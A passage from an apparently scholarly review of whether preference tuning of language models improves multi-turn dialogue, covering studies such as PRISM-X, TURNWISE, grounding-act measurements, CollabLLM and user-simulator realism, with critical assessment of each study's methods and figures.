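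There is also a good case for pooling everyone's votes once the right people are included. People want many of the same things from an assistant, and pooling averages out individual mistakes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the PRISM participants two years later to measure how much is lost by pooling. Participants talked to four Llama models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard model. The second had extra DPO training on everyone's PRISM votes. The third was trained on the same votes but also learned a separate representation of each person. The fourth was given a written description of the participant.

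On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the standard one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Pooling therefore achieved about three quarters of the personalised model's gain. The model with the written description did worse than the standard one, largely because its replies were shorter.

This is encouraging for pooling, but length explains much of the pooled model's advantage and less of the personalised model's. The median PRISM participant had also supplied only 19 comparisons, so more data per person might make personalisation more useful. Everyone who judged the models had contributed votes to their training, so the experiment can't show how well pooled votes serve people outside the pool.

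Kirk, Liu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could simulate raters, which could be a cheap way to broaden the pool. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same conversations. Its overall ranking of the four models was close to the human one, but it identified a participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants weren't perfectly consistent either, as their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to compare models on average, but they are a poor substitute for asking people how their preferences differ.

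Training on pooled votes produces one model for everyone, even if the pool is perfectly representative. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. For the Cambridge request, recruiting more Americans might turn a 60:40 vote for the English plan into a 60:40 vote for the Massachusetts one, and the model would then write the wrong plan for people who meant the English city.

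A broader pool of raters, drawn from more countries, would still lack information that only the person who wrote a request has about what they wanted. In the mouse-tracking study, raters judging the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' requests from outside chose the same reply as the original crowdworker only 59% of the time. Part of that disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency, since the crowdworkers might not have repeated all their own choices.

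## Does preference tuning improve dialogue? Models compared before and after

Votes show which replies raters liked, but a model trained on them can learn something slightly different. To find out what it learned, researchers compare it with an earlier version of itself. Comparing it with the pretrained model measures the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning, so isolating the effect of preference tuning requires a comparison with the SFT model.

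### Early wins over untuned models

OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The InstructGPT model was trained with both SFT and RLHF, while GPT-3 had neither, so this comparison can't show how much the rankings contributed. It is also weak evidence about dialogue, since few of the prompts were chat. Anthropic's tests were closer to dialogue: crowdworkers judged replies during a chat, and preferred the models that Bai and colleagues had trained with RLHF to models trained without it.

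As a baseline for Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, with a prompt that demonstrated good behaviour in a dialogue. Raters saw a user's message and three replies, and picked the best reply. One reply came from the model under test, one from a version of the baseline that always searched the web, and one from a version that never did. The full Sparrow system generated eight candidate replies each time and used the reward models to choose one. It did better in these comparisons than models that had only a prompt or SFT.

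All three companies used the same kind of people to supply the training data and to judge the finished models. A model that had learned the raters' biases could therefore win by appealing to them, for example by sounding more confident.

DeepMind also ran a smaller test that depended less on raters' choices. People held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted baseline, asking factual questions and following up on the answers. Some of the researchers then checked the claims and rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, compared with 63% of the baseline's. The participants found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of its conversations and the baseline in 54%.

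This is better evidence because it covers whole conversations, but Sparrow could search the web and the baseline couldn't, which could account for much of the difference in accuracy. In another comparison, all the models could search, and raters judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its source. When each model chose from eight candidate replies, 78% of answers passed for the model trained with reinforcement learning, 76% for the SFT model and 71% for the prompted one. The two-point difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so on this measure reinforcement learning added little to SFT.

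These results mainly support the weakest sense of "more dialogic". The tuned models answered messages in ways that raters liked, and Sparrow did so over several turns. It is less clear whether the conversations met anyone's needs, since trust and accuracy are only part of meeting them.

### Replies later in a conversation

A model that learns from single replies might do worse late in a conversation. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to measure this problem separately from the general quality of a model's answers.

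Each test item ends with a request from AlpacaEval, an existing set of single-turn requests. A language model wrote related questions to go before it, up to a total of eight user messages, and GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies. The model under test writes only the last reply. The last request makes sense by itself, so the researchers can also send it to the model without the earlier conversation.

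They report two scores, both with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first is how often the judge prefers the model's reply at the end of the conversation to GPT-4's reply to the request alone, corrected for length. The second is how often it prefers that same reply to the model's own reply to the request alone, so a score below 50 means the model answers worse in conversation than when given only the request.

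The researchers trained several versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Training | Against GPT-4, request alone | Against GPT-4, end of conversation | Against its own reply to the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| SFT with 10,000 added conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| DPO on single-turn pairs | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 |
| DPO with 10,000 added conversations | 43.8 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
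| DPO with 20,000 added conversations | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 |

Tuning on single-turn pairs raised the score at the end of a conversation from 10.0 to 37.4, a bigger gain than when the model saw the request alone. This is the clearest before-and-after evidence that preference tuning can help in longer conversations, even when the training pairs contain only one exchange. But the score against the same model's replies without a conversation rose only from 30.1 to 35.0, so the judge still preferred those replies about 65% of the time after tuning. Most of the improvement seems to have come from writing better replies in general.

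Adding conversations to the training data did more to close that gap, for both SFT and DPO. With 10,000 conversations, the SFT model scored 42.9 against its own replies and the DPO model 41.2. With SFT, however, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.7 to 61.4, while adding conversations to DPO barely changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest that SFT depends more on the quality of the replies it copies, whereas preference tuning depends on the difference between two replies.

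The researchers labeled the added pairs without human rankings, marking a stronger model's reply as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected, for instance GPT-4.1's over GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so the results may partly reflect a bias toward replies like its own.

The judge might also score good conversational replies too low, because Graf and colleagues gave it AlpacaEval's instructions, which were meant for single requests. If an assistant has already explained what a mortgage is, a good answer to the next question leaves the explanation out, but a judge rating answers for completeness may prefer one that repeats it. Some of the scores below 50 could therefore reflect brevity that a user would welcome.

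Released models have the same gap. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2 against its own replies and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6. Of the ten released models tested, only Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored above 50. These scores can't show whether preference tuning caused the gap or narrowed it, because the companies' models don't come with matching versions from before tuning.

The benchmark measures the first sense of dialogue, taking one's turn well, including in later turns. It can't measure coordination, because the final requests leave nothing to clarify. It also has no user with a goal, so it can't measure whether a conversation succeeds.

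### Where a person would have asked

Shaikh and colleagues tested coordination more directly, using conversations in which a good partner often holds back from answering. They took 100 conversations from each of three datasets: crowdworkers giving each other emotional support, teachers giving English lessons in a chatroom, and one person trying to persuade another to donate to charity.

At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist. They then compared the model's next message with the one the person had written. Because the model's messages were never added to the conversation, an odd one couldn't affect later turns, and the model and the person always responded to the same text.

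In one of the support conversations, somebody who is leaving for a new job says that their friends from work are upset about it. The human supporter replies, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5 expresses understanding and then gives advice about communication.

The researchers used GPT-4 to label each message as a follow-up question, a clarifying question, an acknowledgment or none of these. The paper reports that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these grounding acts. Follow-up questions were on average 64.3% less common, and acknowledgments 83.4% less common. Clarifying questions were 84.8% less common in the English lessons, and GPT-3.5 asked none in the other two datasets.

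These averages reflect a real shortfall, but its size varies a lot between settings and depends on how one averages. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its messages, almost the same as the teachers' 12.0%. The simple average of the shortfall in follow-up questions over the three datasets in the paper's table is about 48%, not 64.3%.

The gap also depends on how an acknowledgment was defined. A message counted only if acknowledging was its sole purpose, so "I see" or "That sounds hard" would count, but not if three suggestions followed. The rule is reasonable because a bare acknowledgment leaves room for the other person to continue. But a model can lose acknowledgments by adding advice, even if it still shows that it has taken in what the person said. Part of the gap therefore measures over-response, or giving more than the person asked for.

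GPT-3.5 also rarely used these acts at the same points as people. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average kappa was 0.11 for both follow-up questions and acknowledgments, and almost 0 for clarifying questions.

Two people would also respond differently, so it would be unfair to expect perfect agreement. The researchers therefore had two self-described therapists or counsellors independently write the next message at 50 points in the support conversations. Their agreement was about 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifying questions, but the last figure is a poor benchmark because it is based on only four questions. For the other two acts, their agreement with each other was still fairly low, but considerably higher than GPT-3.5's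 agreement with people.

### The same test during training

The cause of GPT-3.5's shortfall is unclear because OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training. Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and repeated the simulation on the support conversations as training went on. They saved ten versions of the model during SFT and found no correlation between the amount of SFT and agreement with people. SFT taught the model to behave as an assistant but didn't make it better at choosing when to ask.

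They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, again saving ten versions. Agreement tended to fall with more DPO for all three acts. Its correlation with the amount of training was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation.

Those correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, but not by how much. The table shows the size of the change. For each model, it gives the share of messages containing each act, with agreement in brackets. It includes Llama 7B models from a separate collection, Archangel, which other researchers had tuned on human feedback with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

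| Source of messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
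| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Shaikh and colleagues' own figures for Mistral don't support their conclusion that preference tuning reduces grounding acts whatever the base model or algorithm. After DPO, follow-up questions became less common, but acknowledgments and clarifying questions became more common, the latter from a very low base. Each message has only one label, so the shares can be added up, and the total share of grounding acts rose from 32.6% to 36.0%.

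Agreement fell, but for Mistral the drops were small compared with the uncertainty. Agreement on follow-up questions went from 0.18 to 0.15, with a margin of about ±0.08. The drop for acknowledgments was larger. The SFT model used acknowledgments about as often as people did, while the DPO model used them 1.5 times as often. It may have responded with something like "I see" where a supporter would have asked a question.

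The starting point could also exaggerate the decline. The researchers started DPO from whichever of ten SFT versions had the highest agreement. That version's lead was probably partly luck, and further training of any kind might have reduced it. But a lucky measurement alone would more likely produce one drop at the beginning than a steady decline, so the starting point probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Continuing SFT from the same version, or running DPO with the preferences shuffled, would have been a useful control.

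### Was it the preferences?

UltraFeedback seems to discourage questions. Shaikh and colleagues found at least one question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones.

This doesn't prove that the judge disliked questions. The count includes every kind of question, such as an offer of further help at the end of an answer. Rejected replies could also contain more questions because more of them came from weaker models, which might ask questions for bad reasons. The 4.6-point difference is modest, and most replies in both groups contained no questions. DPO may have changed Mistral's behaviour more by rewarding long, complete answers over messages that only ask something than by penalising questions themselves.

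Since a language model chose the winners in UltraFeedback, the Mistral experiment also can't settle what human rankings do.

The Llama models are better evidence on that point. No one chose the starting model for its high agreement, and the training data combined Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons with ratings from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, and votes on Reddit replies. On average across the three acts, agreement was 42.5% lower after DPO than after SFT alone, and 39% lower after PPO. The total share of messages with a grounding act also fell, from 34.2% to 29.4% with DPO and 28.8% with PPO.

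This is the strongest support for the claim that training on human preferences can make a model worse at coordination, but it comes from only one model for each method, and the paper gives no margins of error. Clarifying questions actually became slightly more common with PPO. The human supporters asked only about 30 of them in the whole sample, so agreement on that act is very uncertain. Reddit votes are also an odd source of preferences for a private conversation, since a reply on a public forum has to be useful to readers the writer can't question.

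A simple instruction had a larger effect on follow-up questions than DPO did. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to use all three acts carefully and not to overuse them, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, up from 10.8% and about 1.5 times as often as the human supporters. Agreement for follow-up questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26, which the researchers consider a minimal improvement, though none of the trained models scored as high. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but their timing was slightly worse than chance. The instruction easily increased the number of questions, so at least for clarifying questions, timing was the harder problem.

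These results cover only attempts at coordination. The people in these conversations never saw the model's messages, so the experiment can't show whether they would have felt misunderstood or received worse support. Human supporters are also an imperfect standard, since a question at a different point might have worked just as well. Logs of real conversations better show what happens after an assistant asks a question or fails to ask one.

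### Errors like a person's

In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024) compared the original GPT-3 with a version trained to follow instructions and one trained with RLHF. They tested whether the models matched verbs to subjects, judged whether sentences were acceptable and recognised plausible events the way people do. The RLHF version was the most human-like, including in its mistakes. It also tended to be less certain where people disagreed more.

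Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, give more details of the verb test. Given "The dog with the cats", the model has to continue with "is" or "are". People often choose "are" because "cats" is plural, although the subject is "dog". On sentences of this type, the original GPT-3 chose correctly 97% of the time and the RLHF version 28%. Across nine sentence types, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's rose from −0.04 to 0.86.

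The researchers call these results preliminary. In this test they compare only the original and RLHF versions, not the version trained to follow instructions, so the change may not be entirely due to human feedback. The original model also did badly on sentences such as "The dogs who ate the cakes", which people usually find easy. Losing this unusual weakness would make the model look more human-like even if it had learned nothing specific from people's preferences. The researchers suggest that raters may unconsciously have favoured text with agreement errors, but they haven't tested this.

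None of the three tasks is a conversation. A model could make the same grammatical slips as people and still never ask what a user meant, so these results aren't direct evidence about dialogue in any of the three senses. They show that tuning for preferred replies can change a model's language in unintended ways.

Whether tuning makes models more human-like in general is also unsettled. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about post-training, which includes SFT as well as preference tuning. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a broader set of psycholinguistic tests and found that models with better scores on other measures weren't necessarily more human-like in their language, and were sometimes less so.

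### Pairs made for dialogue

Mistral 7B and Llama 7B date from 2023 and are small by current standards. More recent studies have mostly tried different preference pairs instead of repeating Shaikh and colleagues' experiment on newer models. The results of these later studies suggest that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as whether a model is preference-tuned.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model with 135 million parameters only on conversation between children and their caregivers, 10 million words in total. They then used DPO to teach it which replies fit. In each pair, the preferred reply was what the child had actually said next, and the rejected one was a random remark by a child from elsewhere in the data. To keep the model from relying on length or repetition, they used replies of equal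 length and left out pairs in which the child repeated the caregiver's words.

The test used new pairs of the same kind. The model got a pair right if it gave the real reply a higher probability than the random one, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose from 64.3% before DPO to 68.4% afterwards, but the model didn't improve on tests of grammar.

The researchers also tried DPO with preferred replies written by a larger language model told to answer like a child. During training, the small model separated preferred from rejected replies even more sharply than it had with the real ones, but its accuracy on real conversations was only 64.9%. It had probably learned to recognise features of the larger model's writing, and these pairs weren't matched for length. Good progress on the training objective was therefore a poor guide to whether the model had learned anything about conversation.

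Reinforcement learning did no better. The researchers used PPO with four rewards, including similarity to a larger model's reply and a language model's score for the answer. Accuracy fell in every case, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. One reward came from a judge instructed to mark down answers that were too short, although young children often answer in fragments. Padovani and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study, and PPO was unstable with some of these rewards, so better settings might have given better results.

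This experiment is about whether a reply fits the previous turn, which is closest to the first sense of dialogue. The pairs didn't involve human rankings, and telling a real answer from a random one is much easier than choosing between a clarifying question and a reasonable guess.

Developers can also make pairs that directly reward grounding acts. *StageWell* (2026) does this for emotional support in Chinese, using four models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. The rejected reply in each pair is one that a model wrote and that has a specific fault. The preferred reply fixes that fault, and the preceding conversation stays the same. Faults early in a conversation are often failing to acknowledge what the person said or asking a question that yields little. Later faults are more often ending the conversation too soon or giving advice that is hard to act on.

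These pairs reflect a view of when to ask a question and when to suggest something, whereas in a general dataset such as UltraFeedback the judge decides this. They also don't reward questions for their own sake, because the fault to be corrected can be a poor question.

*Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) tests DPO on conversations that move between casual chat and practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the trained models against GPT-4o, which had a few examples in its prompt. The SFT model won 11.3% of comparisons on how natural the transitions were, and the DPO model won 33.7%. That rate put the DPO model ahead of GPT-4o, presumably because many comparisons ended in ties.

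Preference tuning on dialogue data seems to have helped here with smooth transitions, which are part of coordination. Ten people also compared the DPO model with GPT-4o over 77 dialogues and preferred the DPO model more than 70% of the time. But that comparison didn't include the SFT model, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the advantage came from the preference pairs and how much from earlier training on the same kind of conversation.

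## Training on whole conversations instead of single replies

In the experiments where DPO lowered grounding agreement, the models learned from preferences about single replies. The cause could be preference learning itself, in which case developers need a different training signal. But if the cause is ranking one reply at a time, developers can keep using preferences and show the judge how the conversation continues after each reply. Several groups have tried this second approach, nearly always with simulated users, because it is expensive to have people continue thousands of conversations.

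### Comparing two conversations

The simplest change is to ask raters which of two whole conversations went better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that raters then don't have to guess what a clarifying question will lead to. It also helps with haggling, where an opening price that looks far too high can be part of a good strategy.

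In Shani and colleagues' method, a model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a judge says only which one ended better. The model still has to learn which replies led to the better result, so the method scores each reply by the estimated chance that the finished conversation will beat another one by the current model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting, this leads to a model that no other model beats in such comparisons.

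The first test of the method used simulated lessons in which a teacher guides a student through a random topic. A language model judged the lessons against a written description of effective learning, and training on whole lessons beat single-turn training. In the second test, a model played a car dealer trying to get a high price. Learning only which of two conversations was better worked about as well as learning from the price itself. Comparisons can therefore teach a model to plan over several turns, at least when a language model or a sale price determines which conversation is better.

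Reward models can also learn from whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC* that most pairs in standard preference datasets are single exchanges or conversations that differ only in the last reply. They made pairs that differ over several turns, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as both user and assistant. The assistant answers what the user asked in the preferred conversation, but in the rejected one it makes up a slightly different request at each turn and answers that instead. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on about 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones.

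To test it, they had an assistant generate up to eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model picked one each time. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations above those guided by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

This is weaker evidence about clarifying questions than it may seem. Every rejected reply in the added pairs is already a poor answer when the assistant gives it, so the reward model never has to learn that an incomplete reply can lead to a better result later. Gemini both wrote the pairs and judged the results, and there was no control with 31,000 extra ordinary pairs.

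### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters undervalue clarifying questions, and tested this idea on short factual questions. Many of the questions in their data have several acceptable answers, often because people interpret the question differently. For example, if the answer depends on which sport "football" means, the data list one answer for each sport. The researchers treated each answer as what one simulated user wants.

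To label the training pairs, they have a model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each question, and the model then gives that user a final answer. The score for each question, and for the direct answer, is the share of users who get the answer they expected. If a question ties with the direct answer, they prefer the direct answer, so training doesn't reward the model for asking when it doesn't help.

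In the main experiment, the model always asked a clarifying question, so the researchers could run DPO on the same candidate questions and change only how they ranked them. One ranking came from an off-the-shelf reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Another used the probability of the expected answers after the user's reply, and a third used the number of correct final answers, as described above. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a model gives the expected answers and fall when it gives others.

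| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT to ask first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO, ranked by the single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO, ranked by probability of the expected answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Then DPO, ranked by correct final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by correct final answers beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both used DPO, so DPO can teach a model to ask better questions if the labels reward them. But the judge had access to the correct answers as well as the next turns, and the reward model had neither. Looking ahead also wasn't always enough, since with Llama 2, ranking by probability did worse than the single-turn reward model.

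Scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, for example from 31.0 to 38.3 with Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, may have given hints, because it saw the target answer while writing its reply. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer but not ones that hinted at it. A real person who asks when a bridge opened usually couldn't give a hint such as the decade, because they don't know it.

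The researchers also trained models that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, at 61.9% compared with 55.4%. This fits the training labels, which reward asking when it helps this particular model, even if a person would not find the question ambiguous.

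### Keeping the conversations that helped

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) also judges questions by what follows but doesn't use preference pairs. It starts with everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and invented people who might make them. GPT-4 reads a description of each person and writes an ideal answer for that person. The model in training, Mistral 7B, doesn't see the description and has to ask questions of another language model, which plays the person.

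For each request and person, the researchers simulate ten conversations of up to three questions. They keep the one after which the original model gives the ideal answer the highest probability. The method maximises

$$J = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\big[\log p_{\text{start}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij})\big]$$

Here $t_i$ is a request, $s_{ij}$ is a conversation about it with person $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the ideal answer for that person. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over conversations, and $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability according to the original model. The researchers then use SFT to train the original model on the questions in the conversations they kept and on answers based on those conversations. The resulting model generates the next round of conversations.

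After two rounds, GPT-4 picked the trained model's answers over the initial model's on 72% of tasks. The training had to include answers as well as questions. When the researchers trained only on questions, the model lost the ability to answer and kept producing questions instead, and its win rate fell.

The ideal answers are a questionable target, though. One of the invented people is Zara, an astrophysicist who likes sailing and exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. GPT-4's ideal interview advice for her compares unexpected questions to the letters and recommends a relaxing routine, "just as sailing calms you". Asking about her hobbies makes this answer more likely but doesn't make the advice much better. GPT-4 also judged which answer suited the person, so it may have rewarded the same kind of personal detail.

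STaR-GATE shows that a model can use the results of its questions to learn to ask. It doesn't show that training on single-turn judgments would have done worse, because the researchers didn't try it.

### Scoring a reply by the conversations that follow

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extend the approach to any kind of reply, including drafts and suggestions. They define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply as

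$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j \sim P(t^f_j \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g)\big]$$

In this formula, $m_j$ is the model's reply at turn $j$, $t^h_j$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and $g$ is the user's goal. $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation including the new reply, and $t^f_j$ is one way it might continue. $P$ gives the probabilities of the possible continuations, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. The reward of a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it.

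The score $R^*$ adds together task success, a length penalty, and a language model's rating of the conversation. Task success can mean, for example, that the final code works. The penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and covers qualities such as how engaging the conversation is.

Simulating every conversation to the end would take a lot of compute, so the researchers simulate only two turns ahead, three times for each reply. GPT-4o mini plays the user, with access to the goal (for instance, a finished article) and instructions to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and keep its messages short. The researchers rank replies by average score and train Llama 3.1 8B on the results with SFT and DPO. They also train a version with PPO.

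They compare the trained model, CollabLLM, with the original Llama and with the same Llama prompted to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, on three tasks. In the document task, the user wants something close to an existing article, and BLEU measures how much of the wording overlaps. The other two tasks are writing code that passes tests and solving hard maths problems. The table shows results for the version of CollabLLM trained with DPO on newly simulated conversations.

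| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Llama prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.5% over the prompted model, but this figure is relative. In maths, the gain is 4 percentage points, or eight more problems out of 200. Conversations also became shorter. In maths, CollabLLM wrote about 2,370 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,900 for the prompted model.

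They also report that interactivity rose by 46.3% on average. That result is less informative, because the judge's instructions gave the highest score to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The training reward also included a rating for engagement, so the researchers partly measured what they had trained for.

The most relevant evidence on whether to score single replies or longer stretches of conversation comes from a smaller experiment on the document task. Wu and colleagues trained models with the same scoring rule but applied it to the immediate reply alone or to the reply plus the next one, two or three turns. The models whose reward included later turns scored better on wording, length and interactivity than the model rewarded only for the immediate reply. They also outscored a model trained on a language model's ratings of how helpful each reply was.

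In one of their coding examples, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other first asks what the user prefers. The helpfulness judge rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero for code correctness, since the first was wrong and the second contained no code yet. When the scoring took the next two or three turns into account, the question scored much higher.

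CollabLLM also asks for clarification more often when it isn't needed. On a separate set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, compared with 10% for the original Llama. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for Llama, and distinguished between the two kinds better than Llama did.

The researchers then tried the three assistants with 201 people on Mechanical Turk, who each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of them. About 57% of those using CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original Llama. Wu and colleagues report 17.6% higher satisfaction, and CollabLLM's users took 10.4% less time than the original Llama's. One participant liked being made to think of new things, and another complained about having to repeat information.

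This study goes further than most experiments on clarifying questions, since real people completed a task and judged the result. But its rules favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to write notes about their ideas beforehand and could not paste them all in at once. They had to complete at least eight exchanges, and the instructions told them to make an effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Someone who could have pasted in the notes and left after two messages might have preferred the original Llama. The study also didn't include a model trained with the same scoring rule on single replies, so it can't show how much looking ahead contributed to people's ratings.

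### When the user is simulated

A method that looks ahead in a conversation depends on how closely its simulated users behave like real ones. If simulated users always answer questions patiently, a model may learn to ask more questions than real users would tolerate.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 language models playing users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and wrote in similar styles. They showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity and gave more positive feedback. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

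Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how this affects training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning and scored each whole conversation with two language model judges. The copies differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One copy trained with a language model instructed to act like a user. Another trained with the same language model after it had been fine-tuned on messages that real people sent to ChatGPT's underlying models.

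In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. The first assistant had learned to score well with the role-playing model, but this didn't carry over to people. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-playing models being too predictable, whereas people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

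More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, the first assistant beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, raised the figure to 61.3%, but with the fine-tuned simulator it was 68.4%. A larger role-playing model made little difference, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the figure to 75.0%. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest for creative writing and not statistically significant for maths and coding.

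The role-playing model's instructions resembled those in CollabLLM and included the same advice to avoid being too detailed. CollabLLM still did well with real people, perhaps because its participants had to stay for eight exchanges and were told to cooperate, which made them behave more like simulated users. Differences in the base models, rewards and tasks could also explain the result.

STaR-GATE shows a milder form of the same problem. Its win rate fell from 72% to 65% and 62% when other language models simulated the user. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using one simulator for training and another for testing, though both were given the answer the user wanted.

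Researchers are also training simulators to judge the assistant from the user's point of view. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes one that writes the user's messages and rates every turn. If its ratings match those of real users, it could detect irritation that a final task score misses.

### Using what the user says

Asking a good question helps only if the model can use the reply. Andukuri and colleagues tested this by having the original model write answers based on the trained model's conversations. The original model's answers won at most 57% of comparisons, and only 50% after the third round, whereas the trained model's own answers reached 72%. Much of STaR-GATE's gain therefore came from learning to use the conversation rather than from asking better questions.

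The main results of Zhang and colleagues do not cover this problem, because one model asked the question and a separate one answered afterwards. Merging the two into a single model, as in a typical assistant, lowered the F1 score by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, separately measured whether models ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and whether they then answer correctly. The conversations were about financial tables, and in one the user asks for a product category's sales without giving the year. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 5.3%. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, these rates rose to 68% and 71%, and both models still answered almost all the clear questions directly. But when they correctly chose to ask, Llama gave the right answer afterwards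 only 28% of the time and Qwen 18%.

Su and Healey conclude that answering after the clarification is now the main bottleneck. The models' questions may still be part of the problem, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" to any that didn't resemble the expected one. The models also got only 37% and 35% of the clear questions right, so the financial material was hard for them even without ambiguity. Adding a synthetic exchange to each training conversation raised Llama's overall accuracy from 34% to 38%, but adding more brought only small further gains.

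Training on whole conversations will therefore teach a model not to ask questions if it can't use the user's replies. That may be the right lesson for a weak model, since its questions waste the user's time. But the score for the whole conversation doesn't show developers whether to improve the model's questions or its later answers.

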